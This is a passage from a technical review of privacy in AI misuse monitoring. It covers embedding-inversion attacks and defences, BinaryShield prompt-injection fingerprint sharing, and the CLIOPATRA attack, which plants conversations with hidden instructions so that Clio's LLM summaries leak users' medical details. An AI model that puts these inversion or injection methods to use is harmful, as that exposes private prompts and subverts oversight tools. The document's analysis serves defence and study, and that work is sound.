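| Task | Attacker's token F1, original | Attacker's token F1, protected | Task score, original | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.9 | 4.8 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
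| Whether one sentence follows from another | 96.5 | 5.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Finding the most similar question | 98.2 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Summarising a text | 95.2 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 38.3 |

The claim that Eguard protects over 95% of tokens is based on results such as the drop in the attacker's F1 from 93.9 to 5.3 on film reviews embedded with OpenAI's ada-002.

Two further attackers knew about the defence and had access to it. One trained its inverter on many protected vectors and reached an F1 of about 6. The other trained a network to turn protected vectors back into the originals before inverting them, and recovered less than 8% of the tokens. These are adaptive attacks, but Liu, Yao and colleagues ran them only on the film reviews. A vector can support sentiment analysis while keeping only one fact about the review, so the defence's success on that task is weak evidence that it would work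 for vectors that must support search. Neither attacker corrected its guesses by embedding them again, as vec2text does.

The F1 scores are also suspiciously low. Most texts contain words such as "the" and "is", so an attacker who ignored the vectors and wrote typical film reviews would probably get more than 4% of the tokens right. The scores may therefore be low partly because the inverters failed to learn, rather than because the vectors contained no recoverable information.

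The search result suggests another attack on Eguard. If protected vectors still lead to the most similar question 96.7% of the time, an attacker with access to the filter can embed a list of guessed questions, apply the filter, and find the question whose vector is closest to a stolen one. This attack might work even though GPT-2 recovered few tokens.

A filter like this also has practical drawbacks for monitoring. Security teams keep old vectors partly to find kinds of misuse not yet described, but a filter trained to preserve what known tasks need may remove the information that would reveal them. An operator would have to train a new filter for each encoder, because both privacy and usefulness declined when Liu, Yao and colleagues applied a filter trained on one encoder to another. Huang, Hong and Wei left Eguard out of their tests because no open-source version existed.

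### Hiding the embedding with a secret rotation

An operator could instead keep all the information and disguise it. Multiplying every embedding by the same secret rotation matrix *R* changes the numbers but preserves the distances and angles between embeddings. The monitor works as well as before, and an ordinary inverter produces nonsense.

An attacker can undo the rotation with enough known pairs. Let *Z* be a table whose columns are 768 known embeddings of 768 numbers each, and let *Y* contain the rotated versions that the operator stored. Then

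*Y* = *RZ*, and so *R* = *YZ*⁻¹.

The inverse exists if none of the 768 embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, which is usually true when the prompts are varied.

In two dimensions, two pairs of original and rotated embeddings are enough to recover the rotation. If an attacker knows that (1, 0) became (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) became (−0.8, 0.6), they can work out that a stolen vector (−0.28, 0.96) was originally (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.28, 0.96). They can then give the original embedding to any inverter built for that encoder.

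Known pairs may be easy to get. Before breaking in, the attacker could send 768 prompts to the service from an ordinary account, embed the same prompts with the same encoder, and later find the stored versions by account number or timestamp. With fewer pairs, the attacker can still recover the part of every stolen vector that lies in the directions the known embeddings cover.

An attacker without any pairs might succeed with mini-vec2vec, which searches for a rotation between two encoders' embeddings. Matching a rotated store to the same encoder's ordinary embeddings should be easier, because they have exactly the same geometry. Dar's experiment did not cover this case, but its results give an operator good reason to test it.

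### ALGEN against secret transformations

Chen and colleagues tested two secret transformations as defenses against ALGEN, their attack that uses leaked pairs to map a victim's vectors into the attacker's embedding space. One, the watermarking method WET, multiplies each embedding by a secret matrix and scales the result to length 1. The other shuffles the numbers in every vector into the same secret order. The accuracy figures are for a classifier that judges how two sentences relate.

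| Encoder | Rouge-L, no defence | Rouge-L, WET | Rouge-L, shuffled | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, WET | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| GTR | 37.4 | 35.6 | 31.0 | 60.5% | 53.5% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 38.2 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 74.5% | 64.5% | 72.0% |

Random vectors scored a Rouge-L of 12.4, so the attack still recovered much of what it had recovered without a defence. It adapts automatically, because the attacker fits a conversion matrix to whatever vectors leaked. If the operator multiplies its vectors *V* by a secret matrix *T*, the best conversion changes from *W* to *T*⁻¹*W*, and

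(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*W*) = *VW*.

The inverter receives the same vectors as before, and the attacker never needs to know that a defence exists.

By this reasoning, shuffling should not have lowered the score. The converted vectors were as close to their targets as before, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for T5, so the reason for the lower scores is unclear. WET hindered the attack most with ada-002, perhaps because the attacker had at most 1,000 pairs, too few to fully determine the conversion for vectors of 1,536 numbers.

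The abstract of the ALGEN paper describes all the defences tested as ineffective, but the results do not support this for local differential privacy. With that defence, Rouge-L was 11 to 13.5 for every encoder, about the same as for random vectors. Chen and colleagues also report that classifiers stayed almost as accurate as before at the weakest privacy setting. The defence may have affected the classifiers less than the attack because they learned from as many as 1.6 million protected examples, while the attacker had at most 1,000 pairs. An attacker with far more pairs might do better.

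### DeepInvert against disguised language models

Huang, Hong and Wei tested nine ways to disguise vectors in a related setting. A user's device runs the first layers of a language model, disguises the vector for each token, and sends the vectors to a company that runs the remaining layers. The company is the attacker, and it knows the disguising method but not the user's secret, such as a random reordering of the model's vocabulary.

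In the DeepInvert attack, the attacker first disguises other texts using the same method with new random secrets, then trains an inverter on the results. Against the ObfusLM method, the attacker used seven different secrets so that the inverter would learn patterns that do not depend on any one of them.

The attacker then continues training the inverter on the real disguised vectors, although their tokens are unknown. The inverter predicts the tokens with a few vectors masked, and is trained to make the same predictions with more of them masked. This teaches it to use the surrounding vectors, which still carry the structure of ordinary sentences.

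On film reviews protected with ObfusLM, the DeepInvert attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens, while the best earlier attack recovered 26.2%. ObfusLM also lowered the model's accuracy from 95.4% to 86.4%. DeepInvert's result depended on which of ObfusLM's disguised vectors the attacker could train on.

| Disguised vectors used in training | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 other reviews | 40.2% |
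| 1,821 other reviews | 54.5% |
| 1,821 other reviews and the target reviews | 73.5% |

An attacker who steals a copy of the whole store is in the situation described in the last row, because they can use the stolen vectors to train a model that inverts them.

SentinelLMs, another method of disguising embeddings, reorders the vocabulary and applies a glide reflection (a mirror image combined with a shift), which leaves all distances unchanged. DeepInvert recovered essentially every token, while the simpler method of looking for the closest public token vector recovered 87% to 95% of them.

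DeepInvert recovered 80.4% of all tokens in medical questions disguised with ObfusLM on an eight-billion-parameter model, and 76.9% of the sensitive ones, such as medical terms and names. In one case, it revealed that a 32-year-old woman had come to the emergency department with vomiting and was taking fluoxetine for depression. It got her temperature and pulse wrong and changed "major depressive disorder" to "minor depressive disorder".

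CAPE and DP-Forward, the methods that best resisted text recovery, add noise to normalised vectors, but at the recommended settings the model could no longer find any names in a text. On simpler tasks, such as classifying a review as positive or negative, some noise-based methods limited recovery while keeping the model accurate. Noise-based methods are therefore more promising for a monitor that only runs a classifier than for one that searches old prompts.

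All these results are for vectors of individual tokens, so the recovery rates apply more closely to logged activations than to an embedding store.

### Encryption that keeps distances

Ordinary encryption makes a stored vector useless to anyone without the key. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an experiment that fed encrypted vectors to a small language model as if they were embeddings. The model wrote grammatical sentences unrelated to the original texts, and it did the same when given random numbers. Fluent output therefore doesn't prove that an inverter has recovered anything from the original text.

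But a monitor cannot measure similarity between vectors encrypted this way. It has to decrypt them for each search, so an intruder or employee who controls the search system can read them.

Distance-preserving encryption lets the monitor compare vectors without decrypting them. In Scale-and-Perturb, which Fuchsbauer and colleagues published in 2022, the encrypted vector is

*c* = *sz* + *u*,

where *s* is a secret number and *u* is random noise with a length of at most *sβ*/4. The operator chooses *β*. If one stored vector is closer to a query than another by more than *β*, it remains closer after encryption. Someone with the key can regenerate the noise and recover the exact embedding.

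The secret number *s* adds almost no protection. It does not affect cosine similarity, and if the original embeddings have length 1, the attacker can estimate *s* from the length of the encrypted ones. Dividing by *s* leaves the original embedding plus noise of length up to *β*/4. With *β* = 1.12, that limit is 0.28, the same length as the Gaussian noise that failed to stop DAEI. An operator can add a secret rotation, but an attacker with known pairs could recover it as before, using somewhat more pairs to average out the noise.

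Any scheme that lets a monitor compare encrypted vectors also lets a thief compare and link them, even if nobody recovers the original embeddings. A thief who learns what one prompt says then knows roughly what the most similar prompts are about. Changing the key every month would limit this to one month's prompts at a time, but the monitor could no longer compare prompts from different months without decrypting them. Methods that calculate similarities on fully encrypted data can avoid this leak, but Huang, Hong and Wei note that they still require a great deal of computation and communication.

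## Sharing attack fingerprints between services

An attacker who finds a prompt that works against one AI service will often try it on others, which may have no way to learn about the first attack. Privacy laws and contracts can forbid a company from sharing users' prompts with other services, even its own. Microsoft's BinaryShield instead shares fingerprints, which are prompt embeddings reduced to bits and partly randomised. It recognises most reworded attacks, but its formal privacy guarantee is very weak, and its designers did not test whether anyone could turn the fingerprints back into prompts.

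### Attacks that no single service can see

Some misuse looks harmless until someone compares several accounts or services. In illicit distillation, for example, a company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies involved spread their requests over many providers and platforms to avoid detection.

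Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three distillation campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One typical prompt told the model to act as an expert data analyst, as many honest customers do. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the campaigns.

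BinaryShield addresses a narrower problem, prompt injection. Gill and colleagues use the term to include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In one of their examples, a cloud provider runs AI services for two customers whose contracts require their logs to be kept separate. If one attacker targets both, each security team sees an isolated incident.

### From a prompt to a fingerprint

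When a service flags a prompt, BinaryShield processes it in six steps.

1. Software replaces personal data with placeholders. An instruction to transfer $5,000 from John Smith's account keeps its structure but loses the amount, the name and the account number.
2. An encoder turns the redacted text into an embedding.
3. The service reduces each number to its sign, which takes one bit.
4. It flips each bit at random with a fixed probability.
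5. It broadcasts the result to the other services, along with details such as the region and the tools that the model used.
6. Each receiving service makes fingerprints of its own logged prompts in the same way and counts the bits in which each one differs from the new arrival. This count is the Hamming distance. The service treats every prompt below a chosen distance as a match and reports back only the number of matches.

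The fourth step is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. If everyone gives the opposite of the true answer with a known probability, nobody can be sure about any one person, yet the totals remain usable. BinaryShield keeps each bit with probability

*p* = e^α / (e^α + 1),

where α is a setting that the operator chooses. A smaller α means more flips. In their main tests, Gill and colleagues used α = 2, which gives *p* ≈ 0.881 and a flip probability of about 0.119. In a fingerprint of 768 bits, about 92 flip.

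Matching still works because the flips are rare enough. Two separately randomised copies of the same vector differ at a bit when exactly one copy has that bit flipped. The probability of this is 2 × 0.881 × 0.119 ≈ 0.21, so the copies differ in about 161 bits. Two unrelated random vectors differ in about 384. For one set of reworded attacks, the best threshold was 276, between those two values.

The redaction step may do more for privacy than the flipping, since no inverter can recover a name that never reached the encoder. But Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the redaction software can miss some names. It also does not look for mentions of HIV or a pregnancy, so these would normally stay in the text. Services share the region and tool details without any noise. Gill and colleagues treat them as harmless and left them out of their tests, but in a small region the details could narrow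 down who sent a prompt.

### Finding reworded attacks

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword real attack prompts that other researchers had collected. In some versions it replaced one to twenty words with synonyms, and in others it paraphrased the whole prompt. They tested whether BinaryShield could distinguish pairs of related attacks from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts.

They compared it with SimHash, an older method that computes a bit string from a text's words, so texts with mostly the same words get similar strings. The F1 score in this test combines precision, the share of reported matches that were correct, with recall, the share of related pairs that the method found.

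| Rewording | F1, BinaryShield | F1, SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words replaced | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Whole prompt paraphrased | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The advantage on paraphrases is what one would expect, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning but few of the words.

BinaryShield's F1 of 0.94 comes from a test with equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, and it would be much lower in a real log, where most pairs are unrelated. Its precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 imply that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with ten million harmless prompts would produce about 800,000 false matches. Attacks may resemble ordinary prompts less than ordinary prompts resemble one another, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce 800 false matches. The 8% rate also shows that real prompts are closer together than random vectors, so the gap between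 161 and 384 bits is an ideal case.

A second test was closer to a real search. Gill and colleagues hid the paraphrased attacks among up to 100,000 real chatbot conversations and used each original attack as a query. In the largest log, a search using BinaryShield fingerprints made from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large ranked the right paraphrase first for 79.2% of queries and in the top five for 92.9%, compared with 85.3% and 96.5% for ordinary embeddings. BinaryShield lost little accuracy as the log grew, since it had ranked the right paraphrase first for 81.1% of queries at 10,000 entries. Comparing 968 attacks with the largest log took 0.38 seconds with BinaryShield and 14.5 seconds with ordinary embeddings.

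Every query in this test had a paraphrase in the log, so the test did not measure false alarms when the log contains no related attack. An analyst who reviews only the five closest results for each new fingerprint would avoid hundreds of thousands of alerts but would miss any copies of a widespread attack beyond the fifth.

Stronger noise quickly reduced accuracy. These results are for a log of 50,000 entries, except the α = 2 row, which is for 100,000.

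| α | Bits flipped | Right result first | Right result in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% | 26% |
| 1 | 27% | 44% | 65% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 93% |
| Ordinary embeddings | none | 86% | 97% |

At α = 0.1, BinaryShield never ranked the right result first.

### What the random flips guarantee

Gill and colleagues describe α = 2 as meaningful privacy protection, but α applies to one bit. Two prompts can differ in every bit, so the differential privacy guarantee for the whole vector adds up all the bits:

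ε = 768 × 2 = 1,536.

The search test used 3,072 bits per prompt, which gives ε = 6,144. At ε = 1, a fingerprint can favour one prompt over another by a factor of at most 2.7, but at ε = 1,536 that limit is a number with 668 digits. Reaching ε = 1 with 768 bits would require flipping each bit with probability 0.4997, which leaves almost pure noise.

The guarantee is stronger for prompts that are nearly the same. If two prompts differ in *k* bits before the flipping, the limit is e^(α*k*). For a single bit, the limit is about 7.4, so the fingerprint gives only a modest hint. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ in about 78 of 768 bits, so their limit is e^156, which is too large to be useful in practice.

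Someone with a fingerprint can therefore still test guesses. The clean bits of the correct text differ from the fingerprint in about 92 places, give or take 9. Those of a related text with a similarity of 0.95 differ in about 151 places, and those of an unrelated text in several hundred. The employer who wanted to know whether anyone had asked about starting a union could find out from fingerprints almost as easily as from embeddings.

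A 768-bit fingerprint with 12% of its bits flipped can still carry up to about 363 bits of information, according to a standard formula for noisy channels. A typical prompt of 32 tokens takes perhaps 128 bits, so the fingerprint could in principle still identify it, whether or not anyone finds a practical way to decode it.

### Several fingerprints of one prompt

As with noise on ordinary embeddings, an attacker can remove much of the randomness by combining several copies. BinaryShield chooses at random which positions to flip each time it runs, so if a customer's program resends a wrongly flagged prompt five times, the other services may receive five different fingerprints of it. The attacker takes the most common value at each position, which is wrong only if that position was flipped in at least three of the five copies.

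| Copies | Wrong bits out of 768 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 or 2 |

After five copies, the attacker has nearly the same bits as if the service had never flipped any.

As with Gaussian noise, the service can fix this by deriving the flips from the redacted text and a secret key, so that resending a prompt produces an identical fingerprint. Google's RAPPOR (2014), which collected statistics from Chrome browsers, stored each randomised answer and reused it, and Microsoft adopted a similar technique for Windows in 2017. Reusing the flips reduces privacy only slightly, because two fingerprints of the same prompt are already easy to match when their flips are drawn independently.

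The flips have to depend on the text. If a service used one secret pattern of flips for every prompt, an attacker could send it a known prompt, compare the result with the clean bits and work out the pattern. Text-dependent flips have a weakness too, because changing one word in a prompt produces a completely new set. If a program inserts the current time into an otherwise identical prompt, an attacker can still combine the copies, unless redaction removes the time first. Each service also needs its own key, because a partner who held it could confirm a guess with certainty.

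### Could someone reverse a fingerprint?

Gill and colleagues intend the random flips to make reconstruction "practically impossible", but they ran no inversion attack on the fingerprints and acknowledge among their limitations that they did not evaluate reconstruction. Their threat model covers only an adversary who sends prompts to the services and never sees a fingerprint. It leaves out a curious partner, an employee and a thief, whom the privacy protection should stop.

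A partner would be well placed to train an inverter, because it has the encoder, the redaction software and the value of α, and can use them to make fingerprints of millions of texts. It is uncertain how well this would work. Taking signs and flipping 12% of them leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.61 to the original embedding. The Gaussian noise that the DAEI attack partly removed caused far less distortion, leaving a similarity of 0.96. But Zhang and colleagues' search-based attack still had a token F1 of 0.30 to 0.38 when noise had cut the similarity to 0.34. This suggests that a fingerprint reveals something about the prompt, but it is unclear how much, because some of that score must come from common words.

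The prompts most at risk are probably short, harmless ones that the service flagged by mistake, such as a question about someone's medication. Jailbreaks would be much harder to reconstruct because they often run to hundreds of tokens, and a single vector preserves little of the wording of a long text.

As a precedent, online platforms have long exchanged perceptual hashes to find known images of child abuse. These hashes are bit strings that stay almost the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) lists three common types: Microsoft's PhotoDNA with 1,152 bits, Meta's PDQ with 256 and Apple's NeuralHash with 96. Microsoft at first claimed that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. In 2021, the programmer Anish Athalye trained a neural network on pairs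 of pictures and hashes to do this, and it produced blurry but recognisable versions of the originals.

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes successful inversion attacks on PhotoDNA and the first on PDQ and NeuralHash. This matters for services that let people report intimate pictures of themselves by submitting only a hash, because reversing the hash could expose the person it was meant to protect. The attacks build on a method Nick Locascio used on a simpler hash in 2018, training an image generator to approximate a picture from its hash alone.

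Pictures can be approximately reconstructed from NeuralHash hashes, which have an eighth as many bits as a 768-bit fingerprint, so a short code isn't necessarily safe. The generator fills in missing details based on what pictures usually look like, much as a language model would for a prompt. However, these hashes are easier to invert than BinaryShield's fingerprints because they contain no randomly flipped bits, and an approximate picture may reveal more than an approximate sentence. The main lesson is that companies relied on the claim that the hashes were irreversible before anyone had properly tried to reverse them.

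Attackers have also altered harmless images until they had the same hash as a forbidden one. In the same way, someone might write an attack whose fingerprint resembles those of common harmless prompts. If one service flagged the attack and shared its fingerprint, every partner would get false alarms on those prompts.

### Matching without handing over fingerprints

The simplest alternative is to share less. A service could send only a label, such as "hidden instructions in an email attachment", and let its partners search with their own classifiers. This reveals almost nothing about any user, but it does not help partners whose classifiers miss the attack. For a confirmed attack, a reviewer can write a new example without any user's data and send it as plain text. Partners can then embed the example with any encoder and search their own logs. Fingerprints are most useful when warnings have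 to go out automatically, before anyone has read the prompt.

BinaryShield's partners return only a match count, which protects their logs better than returning the matching records would. But a dishonest partner could broadcast the fingerprint of a guessed prompt and learn from a count of one that somebody had typed it. The operators could report small counts only as "fewer than ten" and limit how many fingerprints each partner may send.

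Private set intersection lets two organisations find the items that are on both of their lists without revealing the others. In a common version, one service turns each prompt into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power *a*. The other raises the result to its own secret power *b*. They do the same with the second service's list in the opposite order, and since

(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*,

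identical prompts end up as identical numbers. As a toy example, keep only the remainder after dividing by 23 and take *h* = 3, *a* = 5 and *b* = 7. The first route goes from 3 to 13 to 9, and the second from 3 to 2 to 9. Real systems use values so large that neither side can work backwards.

Google uses a related protocol to warn people about stolen passwords. In a 2019 trial with nearly 670,000 users, its browser extension checked logins against more than four billion leaked credentials without revealing the logins to Google. Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) used a more efficient protocol to compare two lists of about a million items each in 3.8 seconds. Standard versions of these protocols find only exact matches, so they suit jailbreaks that people copy word for word from forums but miss an attack if a single letter changes. Other versions allow small differences but need more computation.

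Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. One service can encrypt the embedding of an attack, and its partner can then compute how similar it is in meaning to each stored embedding without being able to read the attack. Tiptoe, a search engine that Henzinger and colleagues built in 2023, searched 360 million web pages this way in 2.7 seconds per query. Each query took 145 seconds of processor time, spread over 45 servers, and 57 megabytes of traffic. A thousand attacks a day would therefore take about 40 hours of processor time and 60 gigabytes of traffic, which a large provider could handle. Tiptoe was less accurate than an ordinary search engine, ranking the best page at position 7.7 on average instead of 2.3. Apple's Photos app has used homomorphic encryption since 2024 to recognise landmarks from encrypted embeddings.

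A monitor that used this method should reveal only whether a match exists, even though this takes more computation than returning the similarity scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a stored vector, with weights that the sender chose, so a partner who sent 768 suitable vectors could solve the resulting equations and recover every 768-number embedding in the log.

Secure hardware avoids most of the slow computation. Both services send encrypted data to a protected area of a processor, which decrypts it, compares it at nearly normal speed and releases only the result. Signal has used such hardware since 2017 to find which of a user's contacts have the app. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips in their protected mode. But the services must trust the chip maker, the software and anyone with physical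 access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected systems by Intel and AMD. The break-in at NEAR AI showed that a software flaw can also expose requests in a confidential mode.

| Method | Finds reworded attacks? | Measured cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or rewritten example | Depends on the partner's monitor | Reviewer's time | Little, if the reviewer removes all user data |
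| BinaryShield fingerprint | Usually | 0.38 seconds for 968 attacks and 100,000 prompts | Untested inversion; guess testing |
| Private set intersection | No | 3.8 seconds for two lists of a million | Guess testing by a partner |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | 145 seconds of processor time per search of 360 million pages | Recovery of vectors from exact scores |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Under 7% slowdown for typical language model queries | Physical attacks and software flaws |

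Cryptography and secure hardware hide the data during the comparison, but a partner can still learn about the data from the answer. Every method that searches a partner's log therefore requires query limits and minimum counts.

### What AI companies exchange in 2026

The large American developers share safety and security information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026. Their agreement covers information about model weaknesses, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitors.

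The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members had already exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February. Neither document mentions embeddings or fingerprints of prompts. A collection of jailbreaks can serve much the same purpose, since each company can search its own logs for similar prompts without sending anything back.

In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It had identified the companies behind the campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. A fingerprint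 of the expert data analyst prompt would be nearly useless against this kind of misuse because it would also match honest customers. Account and network information works better, but it identifies people more directly than a prompt does.

Companies also publish misuse cases publicly. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September edition of its threat report, Anthropic describes operations in seven areas, including fraud and biological misuse, and says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used invented journalists and a fake think tank. Companies can share attackers' methods in such reports without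 sending users' prompts to partners in bulk.

A wider exchange is still being planned. An alliance of more than 120 organisations announced the proposal in August (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange could publish tests and detection rules based on them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that failures of AI agents often have "no signature to match", because the same agent may behave differently each time. A library of prompt fingerprints would catch such failures only if similar prompts had caused them.

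## Reporting on groups of conversations instead of single prompts

Some monitoring systems use embeddings only to sort conversations into groups, and show analysts a short description of each group instead of prompts or vectors. Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented example. Its reports normally contain nothing about individual users, but researchers who attacked a local copy extracted the illnesses mentioned in some of the medical chats they had added to its input. Google has built similar systems with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but these lose much of the detail about small groups.

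### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with six main steps.

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, under instructions to leave out personal details. If Maria asks for search keywords for her dental clinic in Leeds, the description might be "asked for keywords for a business website".
2. An encoder turns the description into an embedding.
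3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters. It starts with *k* points as centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. The program drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads sample descriptions from each remaining cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
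6. A model rates each summary for privacy, and the program removes any that contain private information.

The encoder processes only the description, not the prompt, so an inverter could at best recover the description. Clio's vectors are therefore less revealing than embeddings of prompts, as long as the first step removes the personal details.

Clio assigned 94% of about 19,500 synthetic chats with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

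### Misuse that shows up only in groups

Anthropic's staff have used Clio to find misuse that they could not have detected from any single conversation. In one large cluster, many different accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Through another cluster, staff found a network of accounts that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Simple text matching would have missed several of these operations because their formats varied.

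Staff also used Clio to check other monitors. They compared a separate model's rating of how worrying each cluster was with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Because these safety runs are meant for acting against particular users, Anthropic skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check described above, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy tests of the research version are therefore weak evidence of what a thief could learn from the results of a safety run. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results, and they review suspicious clusters by hand before banning anyone.

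### The 2026 pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design their own studies with the tool, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams wrote questions that a model answered about each conversation, but they saw only the resulting clusters and counts.

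Anthropic also published those results, so anyone can now search them for traces of individuals. Before publication, its staff read every cluster description and altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study, including ones that described how users had got around safeguards. Anthropic passes clusters that reveal misuse to its Safeguards team.

### Secrets in summaries

A summary can leak a secret by quoting a conversation. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered them. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked planted secrets from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets leaked, but a single leak can expose someone.

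Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran software that deleted strings resembling personal data. No secrets appeared in the remaining summaries, but the number of clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test was easy for the software because its search patterns included the format of the planted secrets. The software would not have caught an identifying phrase such as "the only midwife on the island". Mehta did not test the two defences separately, so it is unclear how much the minimum size contributed.

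### CLIOPATRA

Clio's summaries are not supposed to quote anyone, but an attacker can try to change what the model writes. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection. They added synthetic medical chats as targets and tried to find out which of 47 diseases each one mentioned. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom.

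The attacker inserts conversations that resemble the target's, so that they end up in the same cluster. The inserted conversations contain hidden instructions to reveal medical details in the summary. A minimum cluster size gives little protection, because the attacker can write all the other conversations in the cluster.

Annamalai and colleagues tested four families of models in Clio's role. In the version of the attack shown here, the attacker named a disease only if a matching summary mentioned one.

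| Models | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Correct answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA 3 | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

An attacker who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 16% to 24% of the same targets. The paper's main figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models. The real Clio uses Claude, and Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. Claude left the symptoms out of its descriptions far more often than Qwen did, which made the targets harder to match.

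The attack also weakened as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The few answers it gave with 100,000 chats were still all correct.

Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters, across the four families, from which the attacker extracted a disease. It gave its best privacy rating to more than half of them, on the grounds that the summaries contained no names and only generic medical facts. But an age, a gender and a symptom can be enough for someone who already knows the person to identify them.

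### Could this happen to the real system?

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but commented on the attack's feasibility. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in the descriptions and summaries, and tighter limits on access to Clio.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an attack using planted conversations as possible, but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the study would address. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

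Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy group at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks to examine the clusters from the pilot and could not identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description echoed the software's own text. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, but plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

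Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. They argue that publishing the clusters and admitting outside researchers give people the means and a motive to plant conversations, since a researcher or an acquaintance could know the details of a study. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, which malicious actors reportedly do routinely. The distillation campaigns against Claude show that large volumes are possible.

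The auditors examined studies that had already run, so they could not test planted conversations. But random sampling makes the attack harder than the local experiment suggests. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker can compensate by planting 1,000 times as many, but the target's conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. The odds are better for an attacker who would accept any of thousands of victims, or who attacks a monitor that clusters all of its traffic.

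### Adding noise to the groups

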